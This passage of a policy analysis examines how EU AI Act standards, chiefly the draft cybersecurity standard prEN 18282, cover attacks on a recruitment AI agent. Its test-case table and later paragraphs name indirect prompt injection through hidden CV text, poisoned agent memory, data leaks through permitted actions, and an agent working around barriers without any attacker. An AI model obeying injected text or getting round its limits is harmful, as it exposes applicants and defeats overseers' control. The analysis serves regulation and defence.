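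The Commission's check can be strict. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a substitute for EN 18286. It found "foundational differences" between the concepts of risk in that standard and in the AI Act. Its checklist also calls for reproducible tests and for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices.

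If standards are not delivered or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. The Act does not expressly require this of providers that depart from a standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance in the meantime.

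### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word in its scope statement. According to the proposal for the standard, available from the British standards body BSI, this is because the drafters worked from the March 2024 text of the Act and a draft Commission request from May 2022. That request predates the term "prompt injection" by four months.

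The definitions go further than the scope statement, and most of the test cases match one of them.

| Test case | Nearest definition in prEN 18282 |
|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text in a CV | Indirect prompt injection |
| 2. False note in memory | Data poisoning, including data used in "retrieval processes" |
| 3. Leak through permitted actions | Model input theft |
| 4. Workaround with no attacker | None |

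The draft's entry on data poisoning is the most useful. The Act ties the term to the training data set, but the draft also includes data that a system looks up while running, which describes an agent's notes fairly well. "Model input theft" covers unauthorised disclosure of what a model reads, so it can include the applicants' records in case 3. The draft also counts weak configuration as a model flaw, and this includes "integration settings", which an engineer could reasonably read as covering an agent's permissions.

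Case 4 has no match because the draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties.

The draft's table of contents is less encouraging than its definitions, which do not set out what a vendor should do. For each of the five items listed in Article 15(5), the draft has separate measures for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack, which take up about eleven pages in total. "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)" follow in a clause of at most about a page, without those subdivisions. No heading mentions prompt injection, agents, tools or memory.

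The draft therefore includes prompt injection, at least as a defined term, but covers tools and memory only through broad definitions. A vendor may still have to test for attacks involving tools and memory under the clause on "composite and red-team testing", in which testers combine several kinds of attack. The free sample ends before the requirements begin, so checking this means buying the draft.

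The scope statement also covers organisational solutions, which Article 15(5) does not mention. But the recommended organisational controls are in an informative annex, so a vendor can follow the standard without adopting them. A rule that a recruiter must approve emails to unknown addresses could easily be placed in that annex.

One of the notes may cause problems when the Commission reviews the standard, because it associates cybersecurity risk with threats that "cause harm to an organization", although the introduction also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights. In case 2, for example, the attack harms the applicants the employer rejects, and the employer may hardly notice it.

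CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft cybersecurity standard to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. As far as public records show, the standard was still a draft in early December 2026, so it does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The Commission cited EN 18286 eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. At that pace, it would cite the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, leaving recruitment vendors about seven months to apply it.

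### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set by the first AI request. In October 2025 their technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry could skip the Formal Vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the boards had already paused new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request.

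Skipping the vote defers comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. If a security researcher pointed out in June 2026 that prEN 18282 does not cover agent memory in enough detail, the committee could publish the draft anyway and deal with the problem later. CEN and CENELEC say work on the next version would begin immediately after publication, but they do not say when it would be finished.

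According to CMS, several members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and left the public enquiry open to everyone. CEN has since decided to make direct publication the normal route for its standards, beginning with a first phase of changes in late 2026. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* keeps the Formal Vote for drafts to which the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. This arrangement is better for urgent gaps because the committee can choose between adding the missing material and publishing sooner.

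The shortcuts have had mixed results so far. EN 18286 still went through a Formal Vote. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight as still under development.

### A faster standard with no presumption

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has already published a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. It began as a technical specification, released in April 2025 and based largely on a British government code of practice, and became a full European standard in less than a year. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* expressly includes generative AI. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the standard recognises both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

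The ETSI standard organises its requirements around the stages of a system's life, from design to disposal, rather than around attacks. One requirement is to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which directly addresses case 3. Anyone can download the standard for free.

But the Commission addressed its standardisation request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, and it has not cited ETSI's EN 304 223 under the Act. A vendor that follows the standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity. The vendor can still use it as evidence of the state of the art, and so can an authority investigating a vendor whose agent had far more access than it needed. ETSI could move quickly partly because its standard would have less legal effect, so nobody had to check the wording against each requirement in Article 15.

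### References to a "successor publication"

Legislators can also skip the request and name an outside document, as the Warner bill of 2026 does with NIST's taxonomy "or successor publication". Lawyers call this a dynamic reference, because the legal definition changes without a vote in Congress whenever NIST publishes a new edition.

The update can remove protection as well as add it. If an earlier law had named NIST's 2024 edition or its successor, serialization attacks could have dropped out of the legal definition in 2025, when NIST removed their heading. It may also be unclear which document is the successor, for example if NIST splits its taxonomy in two.

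Some American state courts have refused to let legislatures delegate decisions to the body that writes a standard's future editions. In 1977 Washington State's supreme court considered a prosecution over Valium, which the state controlled only because a federal agency had listed it and a state board had not objected. The court held that the legislature could adopt existing federal rules but not future ones.

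Colorado's 2024 AI act referred to the latest version of NIST's risk management framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. If Colorado had kept its act, a federal administration could have changed one of the benchmarks for a state duty to prevent discrimination without a vote in Colorado.

Companies also need to know which text binds them. US federal agencies may not use dynamic references in their own regulations, so only the edition approved at the time counts. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a Dutch anti-smoking foundation's challenge to a directive that relied on international standards to measure cigarette emissions. The Court held that the standards could not bind the general public because the EU had never published them in the Official Journal, but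 that they could bind companies that had access to them through national standards bodies.

Neither objection is very serious for the Warner bill. NIST is a government agency, it publishes its taxonomy for free, and the bill mainly instructs other agencies to adapt their vulnerability catalogues. The same words in Article 15(5) would be riskier, because a provider could suddenly become liable to a fine.

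The EU's citation system avoids that risk. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, and a revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too. Companies always know which version counts, but an outdated version can keep its legal effect until the Commission cites the new one.

### Whether standards keep the law current

Supporters of the New Approach argue that standards keep a law up to date because experts can revise the standards without going back to the legislature. The toy cylinder and the machinery standards support this for products that change slowly. For AI, the standards have so far been slower than the legislators. Parliament and the Council passed the Digital Omnibus in eight months. The German project record for prEN 18282, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), begins in November 2024,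 and the draft only reached its enquiry eighteen months later.

The standards bodies could answer that updates should be quicker than first editions, because a committee has to agree on basic terms before it can write any tests. That is plausible, but no AI Act standard has had a second edition yet. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that fixed documents can keep pace at all. They propose a regularly updated collection of tests, to which providers could suggest new methods. This would suit attacks on agents well, although someone would still have to decide which suggestions should have legal effect.

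Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominated the AI standards committee and that the public could not find out whom the committee's experts worked for.

The European Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise, much of which is in industry. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which weakens this evidence. The Commission has no official figures, and the only affiliation it can see for each expert is the national body that appointed them. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses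 do have EU-funded representatives in the process, and a trade union representative leads the committee's group on inclusiveness.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

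The Commission's responsibility for that review owes much to *James Elliott* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed rock, and it sued the supplier after the rock swelled and cracked the floors. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, because the Commission requests it, monitors the work and publishes the reference. The Court could therefore interpret the standard, but the standard did not settle what the supplier owed under its contract.

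Once the Commission has cited the standard, the Court can also settle a dispute between a vendor and an authority over whether an agent's notes are data used in "retrieval processes". The Commission responded to the judgment by checking standards more closely. Industry groups have since complained that citation takes longer, so some of the delay results from better supervision.

The German edition of the draft standard prEN 18282 costs at least €149.80, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). A vendor can afford that, but a rejected applicant who wants to know how vendors should protect an agent's memory may decide not to pay. Tamponi and colleagues point out that restricted access also affects research, because academics who cannot read the official definition of robustness often use another one.

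Two non-profit groups challenged this practice after the Commission refused to give them four standards on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. It did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright, which they defend by arguing that sales pay for their work.

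The European Commission reads the judgment as covering only standards that the Commission has cited. On that view, the public can demand access to prEN 18282 once it has legal effect, but not during the enquiry, when comments can still change it. This reading is legally defensible because a draft does not bind anyone, but it is awkward because the enquiry is the procedure's main claim to openness. In its reply, the Commission says that any stakeholder can review a draft during the enquiry, but this is true only of those who pay or whose national body lets them read it.

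A standard can explain a legal duty but cannot create one. Even if the committee added a chapter on agents that work around barriers, a vendor could decline to follow it, and an authority would still need a duty in the Act that covers case 4. That duty might be the robustness duty or Article 9 on risk management, for which JTC 21 is preparing a separate standard, prEN 18228.

The broader definition of data poisoning is less of a problem because it stays within the general resilience duty, even though it goes beyond the Act's list. Because the law is worded generally, the committee can add new attacks to the standard. If Article 15(5) had been a closed list, the committee could have updated the tests for data poisoning but could not have given memory poisoning any legal effect.

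But a standard can narrow a law in practice. Suppose the final version of prEN 18282 requires vendors to test for everything on Article 15(5)'s list but includes nothing useful about memory. A vendor that follows it will claim a presumption of conformity with the whole paragraph. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement, so an authority could reply that the standard does not cover attacks on memory. However, the authority would have to win that argument against a company that had fully complied with the official standard.

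Parliament and national governments can object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also impose restrictions from the start, as it did in January 2025 with the security standards for wireless devices. Those standards allowed products to let users go without a password, and the Commission denied the presumption of conformity to manufacturers that used this option. Such a restriction can stop vendors from relying on a weak part of a standard, but if a test for agent memory is missing, the committee would still have to write one and the Commission would have to cite it.
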